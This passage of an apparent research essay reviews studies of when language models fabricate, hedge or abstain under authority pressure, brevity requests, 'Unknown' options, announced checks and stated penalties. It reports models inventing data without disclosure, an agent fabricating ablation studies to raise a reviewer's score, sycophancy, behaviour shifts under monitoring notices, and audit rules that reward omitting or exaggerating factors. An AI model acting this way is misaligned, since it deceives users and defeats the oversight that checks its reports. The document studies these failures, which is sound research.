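The ranges show that experiments using a single prompt can mislead. GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of transcripts under one authority wording and on all of them under another, so a researcher who tried only one could have called the model either very weak or perfectly robust. The wordings may also be less equivalent than they look, since telling a model that abstaining is not an option orders it to answer, while stressing urgency does not.

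*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) found similar variation in how often pressure made three small models lose track of facts. It compared a standard pressure script with twelve new wordings by two writers. On average, the new wordings had this effect 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the standard script, depending on the model. For one model, individual wordings ranged from 22 points less often to 8 points more often.

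Under pressure from a physician's authority, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B confidently fabricated answers at rates of 0.53 and 0.76, while no other model exceeded 0.15. Gemini had a perfect record under ordinary prompts, which gave no sign of this weakness. The effect also varied with the kind of pressure. Gemini mostly resisted anchoring, in which the user suggests a score, while GPT-4o mini gave way to it more often than to the physician. No model's fabrication rate exceeded 0.16 under anchoring.

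Most of the other models that gave a score under pressure from authority had far lower confidence in it. GPT-5.2, Haiku, Sonnet and DeepSeek had average confidence between 0.16 and 0.27, and they usually chose the lowest pain score. This is a reasonable guess, since almost half of the utterances in the whole collection had a pain level of 1.

Someone pressed for an answer can guess without pretending to know, as long as they make their low confidence clear. If a doctor insists on a number and a nurse answers "one, but I'm guessing", she has done as asked, and the doctor knows to give the number little weight. If she had said "eight" with assurance, the doctor would have had reason to think that she had noticed something. The working test for disregard for truth counts only claims that a model presents as fact, so it would count an answer like the confident "eight" but not the admitted guess.

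The confidence label helps only if the reader sees it. If a hospital's software stores the score but discards the confidence figure, the record will show a pain level of 1 for a patient who may be in agony. The models also report the confidence figures themselves, so a low number might be a habitual response to this sort of prompt rather than a measure of real uncertainty.

Some confident fabrications may be misreadings rather than bluffs. One model gave the transcript "10 inches" a pain score of 10 with a confidence of 1.0, apparently because it misread the length as a rating.

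### Demands for short or quick answers

A request for a short answer makes it harder for a model to abstain, though it still can. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 17 models questions that included some based on satirical articles and other unreliable sources. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. A model can answer "Italy" in one word, but it needs at least a sentence to explain that there is no such plan. When instructed to be concise, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. They tested several neutral and several concise instructions, so the wording of a single instruction is unlikely to explain the drop.

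Models can differ in how closely they follow the same instruction. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brevity shortened the replies of large models by 60% and those of small models by only 15%. If such a request harms one model more than another, the reason may be that the first model shortened its replies more.

Short answers can be as accurate as longer ones. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) told models that the user was in a hurry. Nearly all of them wrote less, yet their accuracy on easy science and arithmetic questions barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, five of the six models became more accurate. The experiment doesn't test whether deadlines make models bullshit more, as Petrocelli expects them to do in people, because every question had a correct answer. Brevity seems to do the most harm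 when the honest reply is longer than the false one.

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how sure the user sounded. When users stated a false claim confidently ("I firmly believe that...") rather than asking whether it could be true, 10 of the 17 models got worse at debunking it, by up to 15%. A confident user puts pressure on the model to agree, which is different from asking the model to sound sure.

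Models often sound sure without being asked to. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible coding requests, such as ones that relied on software packages that do not exist. Two thirds of the resulting hallucinations contained no hedge. Stronger models hedged more often, but 11 requests fooled all 17 models.

### When an "Unknown" option costs correct answers

Making abstention easier can lead models to abstain on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic puzzles and asked them to decide whether each conclusion was true or false. Every puzzle had a definite answer. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third choice, average accuracy fell from about 79% to about 60%, and the models chose "Unknown" for roughly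 a third of the puzzles. The largest drop was in GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on one set of puzzles, which fell from 62% to 23%.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often. In one reply, a model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. However, adding "Unknown" made little difference on four-option questions about subjects such as science and medicine.

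Ling and colleagues then repeated the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers treat as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But guessing between true and false gets half of the answers right, so a model that could solve about a third of the puzzles and guessed on the rest would be expected to score about 66%.

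The option also removed many errors. Roughly calculated from the published averages, wrong answers of "true" or "false" fell from about 21% of all puzzles to 6%. The share of questions that the models answered fell to about 65%, while accuracy on those questions rose from 79% to about 91%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer is, which a prompt can also state.

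The "Unknown" answers were probably not all abstentions, either. In logic puzzles, "unknown" can mean that the premises do not settle the question, and it is the correct answer to some puzzles in both collections. A model that chose it for another puzzle may have made a mistake in logic. This would explain why the models, when asked about their choice, attributed it to the puzzle rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. It might also explain why the option had so little effect on questions about science and medicine. "I can't work this out" would have been a better label for testing abstention.

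The problem may shrink as models improve. Among the post-trained versions of Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, the larger ones chose "Unknown" less often when the puzzle had an answer.

### Is filling in the form just obedience?

One innocent explanation for GPT-5.5's forty fabrications is that a required field is an instruction to supply a value, and the model followed it. On this view, whoever designed the form is at fault for not allowing "unknown" as an entry, and the model was no more asserting the value than an actor asserts a line.

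Some developers want models to fill such gaps. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes a prompt that tells models what to enter when a required value is missing. Unless the form specifies a default, they should enter the first option if the field has a fixed list of permitted values, or hash signs if it is a text field. These entries don't mislead readers who know the rule.

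OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) offers a similar explanation for GPT-5.2's results on a test that asked questions about images that had been removed. The model answered anyway in 88.8% of cases when the prompt set strict requirements for the output, such as a single integer, and in 54% when the requirements were lenient. OpenAI concludes that the model put following instructions ahead of abstaining. That can explain the difference between the two figures, but strict requirements can't explain why GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions without them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, answered about 34% under either kind of requirement.

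In an older experiment, *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios et al., 2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was one of the options, but when neither option was correct, it almost never objected or gave the right answer. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked an option even when the choices were words such as "chair" and "apple". Obedience is almost the only plausible explanation for these replies, since nobody would take "chair" as a sincere answer to a sum.

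When warned that the answer might be missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected or gave the correct sum in 99% of cases, compared with 0.1% without the warning. People also tend to answer such questions as instructed. Of 50 volunteers who answered three similar trick questions among ordinary ones, 14 did not spot any.

A speaker can obey an instruction and still be indifferent to the truth. Frankfurt expected bullshit where circumstances oblige people to talk about things they don't understand, and an employee who bluffs because the boss demanded an opinion is doing both. A model told to answer should therefore be judged by how it uses whatever freedom the instruction leaves it.

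The form with an escape option lets a model choose "insufficient evidence" without disobeying an instruction. GPT-5.5 chose it every time, which supports the innocent explanation that it answered the other form out of obedience. Sonnet and the open-weight models had the same option and mostly fabricated anyway, so obedience doesn't excuse them, although misreading the likes might.

GPT-5.5's failure to follow the instruction against inferring sentiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the form required a sentiment. The model would have been following an instruction either way.

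Whether a model discloses that it is guessing is a better guide, because a model that is only following orders has no reason to hide it. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models research tasks whose data files were empty or nearly so. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from a file that contained only column headings, then wrote a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist.

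One version of the prompt forbade the models to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and another left these orders out. The models used synthetic data to complete the task in 57.1% of runs with the orders and 55.6% of runs without them. Without the orders, undisclosed fabrication fell from 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) to 2 of 63 (3.2%).

Yang and colleagues conclude that pressure affects whether models admit to inventing data, not whether they invent it. The reported totals leave some doubt about this, because they may count the undisclosed cases separately from the other synthetic-data cases. If so, fabrication as a whole also fell when there was no order to carry on, from about 78% to 59% of runs. On either count, models without that order invented data in more than half of the runs, which obedience to the prompt cannot explain. Obedience better explains the concealment, since the prompt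 had forbidden the models to report failure.

In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 inconsistently disclosed that material was missing. For the support tickets, it wrote that no quote was available, and 17 of its 20 lists contained no invented complaints. For the posts, it listed themes from replies that did not exist, although it could have included a disclaimer there too.

The designer could help settle the matter by adding an optional notes field to the required form and changing nothing else. A model that was only following orders would have no reason to leave out of the notes that the required values were guesses. If it left the field empty, or used it to describe replies that nobody wrote, the lack of room for a disclaimer would no longer excuse it.

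## Who is listening and whether they will check

Petrocelli's hostile professor knew the subject, held the opposite view and was going to question what people told him, so the experiment could not show which of these made people more careful. A researcher can vary them one at a time with a language model, by telling it that the reader is a doctor, that the reader thinks the answer is B, or that someone will look up every reference. Researchers have studied the first two a fair amount but the third very little, although it matters most to anyone who hopes to deter fabrication.

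### What the listener knows

Some ways of adapting an answer to a listener's knowledge are harmless. Suppose a smoker asks a model how to quit. Leaving out prescription drugs would be an omission, and saying only that some pills reduce the craving would be a simplification. Repeating a wrong dose that was common in the training text would be an error, and describing a clinical trial that nobody ran would be a fabrication. Good doctors often omit and simplify, so a model that treats listeners differently is not necessarily disregarding the truth.

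In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues asked six commercial models four questions about quitting smoking. The questions came from twelve invented people of different ages, who presented themselves as novices, as fairly well informed or as experts. A program checked whether each answer mentioned any of seven topics, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms.

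Five of the six models covered fewer topics for experts than for novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.17 topics for novices and 2.74 for experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.42 and 3.44. The gap was about half a topic or less for Grok 4.3 and two Gemini models. GPT-5.5 covered slightly more topics for experts, averaging 4.92 against 4.72 for novices.

These results show only omission, because the program could not detect false statements. Sonnet knew the facts it left out for experts, since it gave them to novices. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that models take a claim of expertise as a sign that the user already knows the basics. They add that this can backfire. For example, a lung specialist who smokes may know that a drug exists but never have looked into taking it.

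The experts also differed from the novices in their jobs and smoking histories. One expert was a 40-year-old pulmonologist who had been "a closet smoker for years", while the novice of the same age was an office manager who smoked a pack a day. In its reply to the pulmonologist, Sonnet discussed shame among healthcare workers who smoke and covered only two of the seven topics. It may have been responding to the secrecy rather than the expertise. Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute the gap to expertise alone, and call for a study that holds occupation and smoking history fixed.

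Some of the differences were also medically sound. All six models named prescription drugs less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, and US guidelines do not recommend these drugs for minors. Experts benefited too, since Haiku sent them to a doctor or another authority in only 9% of its answers, compared with 61% for novices.

Petrocelli's experiment about Jim suggests a more worrying possibility, that models make more things up for listeners who know little. Some older evidence points this way. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models were more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seemed less educated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara later found that models did worse for users who appeared less educated or less proficient in English. But a lower score can have causes other than fabrication. The model may refuse more often, or it may treat the user's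 description as a cue to continue the kind of text in which such misconceptions appear.

Newer work on stated identity has mostly measured other things. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 50 medical questions, asked either anonymously or by a user claiming to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for the anonymous user and between 259 and 268 words for the others, so length depended on whether the user stated an identity and little on which one. On another 50 questions about safety, the models warned physicians and researchers roughly as often as anonymous users.

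Sadi and colleagues did not score these answers for accuracy, and an answer's length is a poor measure of its accuracy. In the smoking study, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 562 words for experts and 388 for novices, yet covered almost the same number of topics. Researchers could test for fabrication by asking about a drug that doesn't exist and changing only the user's claimed profession.

Listeners also know what they mean by a question, but a model sometimes has to guess. Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The five models tested asked for clarification or declined in only 33.7% of cases. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

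The models rarely told the user they had guessed. They stated their assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to the incomplete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Not all of these answers were fabricated, because some of the shortened questions still pointed quite strongly to one answer. The models also had a standing instruction to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged them from asking, though a concise answer could still have included the chief's name.

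### What the listener believes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. It is the closest counterpart to Petrocelli's professor who agreed with the participants.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave models multiple-choice exam questions, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Models chose that answer 45.5% of the time when the hint was that a user who is usually correct believed it, and 40.9% when the hint cited a textbook. They chose it only 14.5% of the time when a domain expert had marked it and 9.1% when 87% of people had selected it. The rate was lowest, at 8.2%, when a system message confirmed the answer. Models sometimes pick the hinted answer by chance, but the lower figures suggest that chance explains only a small part of the 45.5%.

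Some of this may not be sycophancy, because the opinion of someone who is usually correct is evidence that a sensible student would take seriously. But an expert's opinion should count for at least as much as a user's, and it had about a third of the effect. Either models give special weight to users, or the small differences in wording mattered. The experiment can't show which, because it had only about 110 trials and one wording per hint.

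*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that answers attributed to human experts swayed models more than answers attributed to other language models. The attributed answers were right or wrong at random, so deferring to the experts did not help. But the models saw each item separately, so they could not learn that these experts were unreliable. They also had to choose from fixed options, so they could not say that they disagreed with the expert but were unsure.

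A listener's belief is therefore hard to use in the working test, which requires a change that has no bearing on the answer. De and Pavuluri's pain experiment partly avoids the problem. The user who suggested a score of 8 might have had good reasons, but the model could see only a sentence about a canoe, which gave it no grounds for confidence. A stricter version would replace the user's belief with a wish, such as "I'm hoping it's B", which puts social pressure on the model without providing any evidence for B.

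Sycophancy also differs from what happened with the friendly professor. The participants already shared his view, so he could only affect how carefully they defended it. To reproduce this, an experimenter would assign a model a position, tell it that the reader agrees or disagrees, and count the facts and sources it invents to defend that position. Ordinary tests of sycophancy measure which answer a model gives, so they can't show whether it supports that answer more carelessly for a friendly reader. A model may also have to please the company that deploys it, as well as the user.

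### Announcing a check

Few if any published experiments measure how often a model fabricates when it is told that someone will look up every claim, although such a test would be easy to run. In the closest experiments, researchers tell a model that someone is watching or will review its work, but they measure something other than fabrication.

Mehta told eleven models that their reasoning was "being monitored and logged for research purposes" and asked them to make sure it reflected how they reached their answers. The models mentioned the misleading hint in 20.7% of trials without the notice and 21.8% with it, which is no detectable difference. The average may hide some variation between models, since Claude Opus 4's rate rose from 7% to 15% with the notice, while GPT-5.2's fell from 2% to 0.5%.

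Stronger warnings did not clearly help. In a follow-up experiment, the rate was 33.2% with the basic notice, 30.5% with a warning that a safety researcher would review the reasoning, and 39.1% with a warning that responses with hidden influences would be flagged. Based on the last figure, Mehta recommends warnings about consequences. But each wording had only about 220 trials, so a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

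Failing to mention a hint is also an omission rather than a fabrication. Mehta calls the omission deliberate because models almost always confirmed having seen the hint when asked afterwards. This is weak evidence, since they could still read the hint when they were asked. Models told to look for hints also reported finding them in 68.2% of questions that contained none. Accuracy is a more relevant measure, and the notice hardly changed it. In another follow-up, models answered 43.6% of questions correctly without the notice and 44.1% with it.

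In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) counted confident errors, but only in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it calculations with a single correct answer. One prompt said that its reasoning would be reviewed and told it to show its steps, while the other asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. At each of two levels of reasoning effort, the model made two confident errors in 24 runs with the first prompt and four in 24 with the second. The difference could be due to chance, and writing out the steps could itself have prevented some mistakes.

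Notices about observation do affect how models write. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious, with 20 debates for each of five notices. Vocabulary became 24.9% more varied between the first and last rounds when the notice said that university researchers were evaluating the debate, and 22.2% more varied when the evaluator was an automated system. The increase was 17.7% when researchers were only an audience, though the messages in that condition were the longest. These measures don't show whether the messages were true. But in Mehta's experiment, GPT-5.2 was no more open about hints when told it was being monitored, so a model can change its style for an observer without disclosing any more.

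A request for references implies that someone may check them, but it does not seem to deter fabrication much. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared prompts that called for citations with neutral prompts and with prompts that permitted abstention. Under the neutral prompt, legal questions had the lowest rate of fabricated citations, at about 18%. When the prompt called for citations, the legal rate was higher than the academic rate and within a percentage point of the medical rate. The legal figures are probably too low, because many legal citations could not be checked and did not count as fabricated.

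Permission to abstain had a clearer effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Ahmed and colleagues asked it for DOIs, permanent identifiers that anyone can use to find a paper. When the prompt allowed it to admit uncertainty, it gave no DOIs in nearly 75% of answers. When the prompt required exactly three, it supplied them in 35% of runs at medium reasoning effort and 25% at high. The scoring did not establish whether those DOIs led to the right papers, so these figures show a greater willingness to answer, not a rate of fabrication.

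### Checkers who can't see the evidence

A real check can remove fabrications after a model has written them, whether or not the model expected to be checked. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), 96.7% of a hiring system's outputs contained at least one fabrication before human review, and 75.0% still did afterwards. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the subtler changes, such as a dropped qualifier or a plausible new claim. An instruction not to add anything, tested separately, worked better than this reviewer, reducing the share of outputs with fabrications to 50.0%, but neither made the system safe to use.

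A critical reader can even make things worse. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent writes a research paper and another reviews it. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the writer often invented some, and the review score then went up. Like the hostile professor, this reviewer could recognize good evidence and objected when it was missing. But its objection put pressure on the writer to respond, and it had no reliable way to check whether the new experiments had been run. A person would have had to go through the results files to find out.

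Some automated checkers also rely heavily on what they are told, much as other models rely on a user's belief. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), models audited the work of chains of other models and had to identify the exact link responsible for an outcome. When the earlier models' suggestion was wrong, hiding their conclusion from the auditor improved its accuracy by 41.2 percentage points in GPT chains and 26.7 in Claude chains. When the suggestion was right, hiding the conclusion lowered its accuracy by 14.7 and 9.0 points. The auditors relied on the conclusion instead of working through the record.

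The same experiment tested for diffusion of responsibility, the human tendency to take less care when others share the blame, and found no effect in either family of models. This is another sign that the social side of accountability does not automatically carry over from humans to models.

### Auditing only what a model reports

Checking every claim is expensive, so most real checks are partial. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the usual argument for why occasional audits can be enough. Suppose an agent gains V if a misleading report passes, loses L if an audit catches it, and finds both kinds of report equally costly to write. If p is the probability of being caught, misleading does not pay when

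p(V + L) ≥ V

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from misleading, an audit only has to catch one misleading report in five to remove the incentive to mislead. This assumes that the agent cares about the gain and the loss. A model in a single conversation may have no reason to care about either unless its prompt or training gives it one.

The auditor's choice of claims also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which the model's own report determines what gets checked. The model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, or factor, influenced its answer. In a question about which of two people will get a job, the factors might include their race, punctuality and experience. An auditor tests a factor by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer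 changes.

Let Δ be the probability that changing a factor changes the answer. The honest rating is Δ, but the auditor knows only D, the fraction of n tests in which the answer changed. A model that reports r for an audited factor loses (r − D)² points. On average this comes to

(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero for an honest model. The second accounts for the error in estimating Δ from only a few tests, and it applies even to an honest model.

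Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor runs three tests. An honest rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 points if audited, while a rating of 0 loses about 0.33. Honesty therefore loses fewer points if the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the rating. But an auditor with a small budget might sensibly concentrate on the factors that the model rates as important. A factor rated 0 would then never be audited and would lose no points, so leaving it out would beat reporting it honestly. This incentive disappears for factors that always or never change the answer, because tests of those have no noise.

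Zhang and colleagues propose spending part of the budget on checks that don't depend on the report. They simulated an agent that always chose the most profitable report, using 4,000 records of how real models' answers changed with the input.

| Audit rule | Factors reported truthfully | Factors left out | Factors exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
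| The same, plus a bonus for each reported factor that is audited | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| At a fixed rate, whatever the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

About 98% of the simulated agent's reports were truthful when a tenth of the budget went to fixed checks and the report determined how the rest was spent.

The first row is probably worse than it looks. The 63.1% matches the share of factors that the agent exaggerated once there was a bonus, and the bonus encourages exaggerating factors that have no influence. If these are the same factors, then without the bonus the agent truthfully rated them at 0 and left out almost everything that mattered.

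A tenth of the budget won't always be enough. The paper proves that honesty beats reporting nothing once the fixed share of the budget passes a threshold that depends on the factors. If every factor changed the answer half the time and got three tests, the threshold would be a quarter of the budget. The proof compares honesty only with reporting nothing, and the evidence against partial distortions comes from the simulation.

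Real models followed these incentives much less closely. Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports and told them to maximize their expected reward. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, the models almost always left out every factor under proportional auditing and told the truth under fixed auditing. This mostly shows that they can pick the largest number from a list when told to. When the prompt described the audit rule without listing the rewards, they chose the truthful report much less often, and their choices depended far less on the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they left out more factors under proportional auditing, but Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models were moving in that direction, not that they had settled on a strategy.

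An ordinary fact-checker uses something close to the proportional rule, because she looks up the claims an answer makes and not the ones it leaves out. If a model did respond to being fact-checked, it could lower its risk of being caught in an error by making fewer claims. That would improve its answers if it dropped claims it had no basis for, but worsen them if it dropped true but awkward facts. An experiment that tells models they will be fact-checked should therefore also measure how fully they answer the questions they can answer.

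### Why a model with no reputation might respond

There are at least three possible reasons why a model might write differently when told that its output will be checked, even though it has no reputation to lose.

One possible explanation is that models imitate how people write when they expect a reviewer, though they may copy the style more than the care. Careful writing contains formal vocabulary, qualifications and precise references, and a model can produce all of these without checking anything. An invented reference even makes a text look more careful. Ling and colleagues similarly argue that when a prompt offers "Unknown" as an answer, models partly imitate the surface pattern of abstention. If imitation is the whole explanation, a notice about fact-checking should have some effect even on a model that has only been pretrained.

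A model may also recognize the notice as a sign that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models internally to make them more or less aware of being tested, and found that the effects on their behaviour varied by task. An experimenter could look for this reaction by announcing a test of something irrelevant, such as spelling. If that reduced fabrication as much as a promised fact-check, the model would be reacting to the test rather than to the prospect of a fact-check. A company then couldn't count on the same effect in everyday use, where most requests don't look like tests.

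The remaining possibility is that models learn habits from graders in post-training. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that phrases about oversight probably appeared in training alongside long explanations, a cautious tone and strict formatting, so the model now produces these whenever such a phrase appears. If so, the effect of telling a model it will be checked depends on what the graders rewarded. A model whose graders looked up the facts may have learned to be accurate when someone mentions a check, while one whose graders only skimmed the answers may have learned to look thorough.

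Careful graders can also reward the wrong thing. When Sadi and colleagues had two people score answers to incomplete questions, both raters marked many requests for clarification as wrong, although the rules counted them as abstentions. In the sample they both scored, they agreed on this mistake in all 19 cases. The researchers found the problem before their analysis and corrected 247 labels. If a developer's graders made the same mistake unnoticed, a model would learn that asking what the user means counts as a wrong answer. Telling it that someone will assess its reply might then make it guess more.

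## Telling a model what a wrong answer costs

Besides announcing that answers will be checked, a prompt can state the penalty for a wrong one, for example that it loses three points while "I don't know" loses none. Some exams use this rule to discourage guessing. A speaker with some regard for the truth should answer fewer questions as the penalty for mistakes rises, and should withhold the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

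### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

This beats the 0 points for abstaining only when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. It is 0 when mistakes carry no penalty, 0.5 when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, and 0.75 when the penalty is three times the reward. The table applies the rule to two guesses, one with a 30% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance.

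| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score of the 30% guess | Average score of the 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | 0.20 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, both guesses are worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the weaker guess loses points on average. The stronger guess on average still gains points with a penalty of 3, but loses one point with a penalty of 9, where the threshold is 0.9.

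A prompt can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing mistakes. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstention 0.75, then answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. Subtracting 0.75 from each of these scores and multiplying by four gives 1, −3 and 0, the scores in the last row of the table.

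*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses another version of this rule, points out that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model accurately estimates its chance of being right. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to guesses that are right only 30% of the time. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, it will make all of these guesses and lose an average of 1.8 points on each, even though it is following the rule perfectly. A bad score can therefore come from misjudging the odds or from ignoring the penalty, and these faults need different remedies.

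### Frontier models and a stated threshold

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proposed stating the scoring in the prompt because ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. They call a test with stated scoring an open rubric and one without it a closed rubric. In February 2026 they tried both on four of the most capable models at the time. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, such as when a particular Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

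In the open version, each question was followed by the credit for abstaining and an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. These thresholds are equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

The models did not abstain enough. The table gives each model's average score per question. A model that always abstained would score 0. The scores for penalties of 3 and 9 are taken from a reprint in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026).

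| Model | L = 1, scoring not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 3, stated | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, so it must have mainly withheld answers that would have been wrong. Abstaining at random would have removed right and wrong answers in proportion, shrinking the score towards 0. Better recall can't explain much of the rise, because GPT-5's accuracy was almost the same when the prompt told it always to answer (50%) as when the prompt did not mention scoring (49%).

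But besides stating the penalty for a wrong answer, the added line told the models that they could abstain and would get credit for it, which might have been enough to improve their scores. Only the further rise in abstention between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 is evidence that the number itself matters, because nothing else changes.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0, so they would have done better to answer nothing. A model scores below 0 when the share of its answers that are correct is lower than the threshold. Gemini's score of −1.50 implies that it answered between a sixth and a quarter of all questions wrong, although the prompt told it to abstain unless it was at least 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues treat the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence, which is plausible, but a model that judged its chances well and applied the threshold loosely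 could have scored the same.

### Penalties that models mostly ignore

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multiple-choice questions under various scoring rules. Under the most extreme rule, a wrong answer lost a point, while a correct answer or a refusal scored zero. Answering could never gain anything, so a model with even slight doubts should have refused. This almost entirely rules out overconfidence as an explanation for answering. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models refused only 6–42% of the time.

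The same models could apply the scoring rule when there was no question to answer. Wu and colleagues offered them a pure gamble with the same payoffs, such as a choice between four boxes, in 100 different wordings, and the models declined it 93–99% of the time. They mostly failed to apply the rule when they also had a science problem to solve. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a difficulty in combining skills, since the model has to find an answer, estimate its chance of being right and decide whether that chance is high enough to justify answering.

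They therefore split the task into three separate prompts, one for each skill. When an error lost eight times as many points as a correct answer earned, the average score on GPQA was −3.66 if the prompt did not mention the scoring and −3.47 if it did. Separate prompts raised it to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave −3.43, hardly better than stating the scoring alone. But separate prompts lowered the average score from 0.41 to 0.36 when a correct answer earned eight times as many points as an error lost, which made even a blind guess worthwhile.

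One sampled reply suggests why models can be too cautious as well as too bold. The model stated 95% confidence in its answer, noted that a mistake would lose 8 points, and concluded that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. But answering would have earned 0.55 points on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8). The model had considered the size of the penalty without multiplying it by the chance of incurring it.

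These six models date from 2024, but newer ones have also shown little response to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini with penalties from 0.1 to 100 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The models hardly changed how often they abstained on GPQA, school mathematics problems or Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

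Wang and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence, which shows both faults at once. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged about 51%. When the penalty is 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, so GPT-5-nano should have declined most of the questions. Yet its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

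The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence exceeded the threshold. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0, and the other nine models' scores also rose. None became positive, because the rule corrected the models' failure to account for the penalty but not their overconfidence in many wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash, whose confidence averaged 89%, improved only from −0.52 to −0.17.

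Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found a similar result with eleven frontier models. The models were told the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed to abstain and instructed to maximize their expected score. With penalties as high as 100, they typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that has rewarded any answer over none. That conclusion is too broad given the improvement in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, but it may hold for the prompts and questions that Mohamadi and colleagues used.

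### One line against a higher threshold

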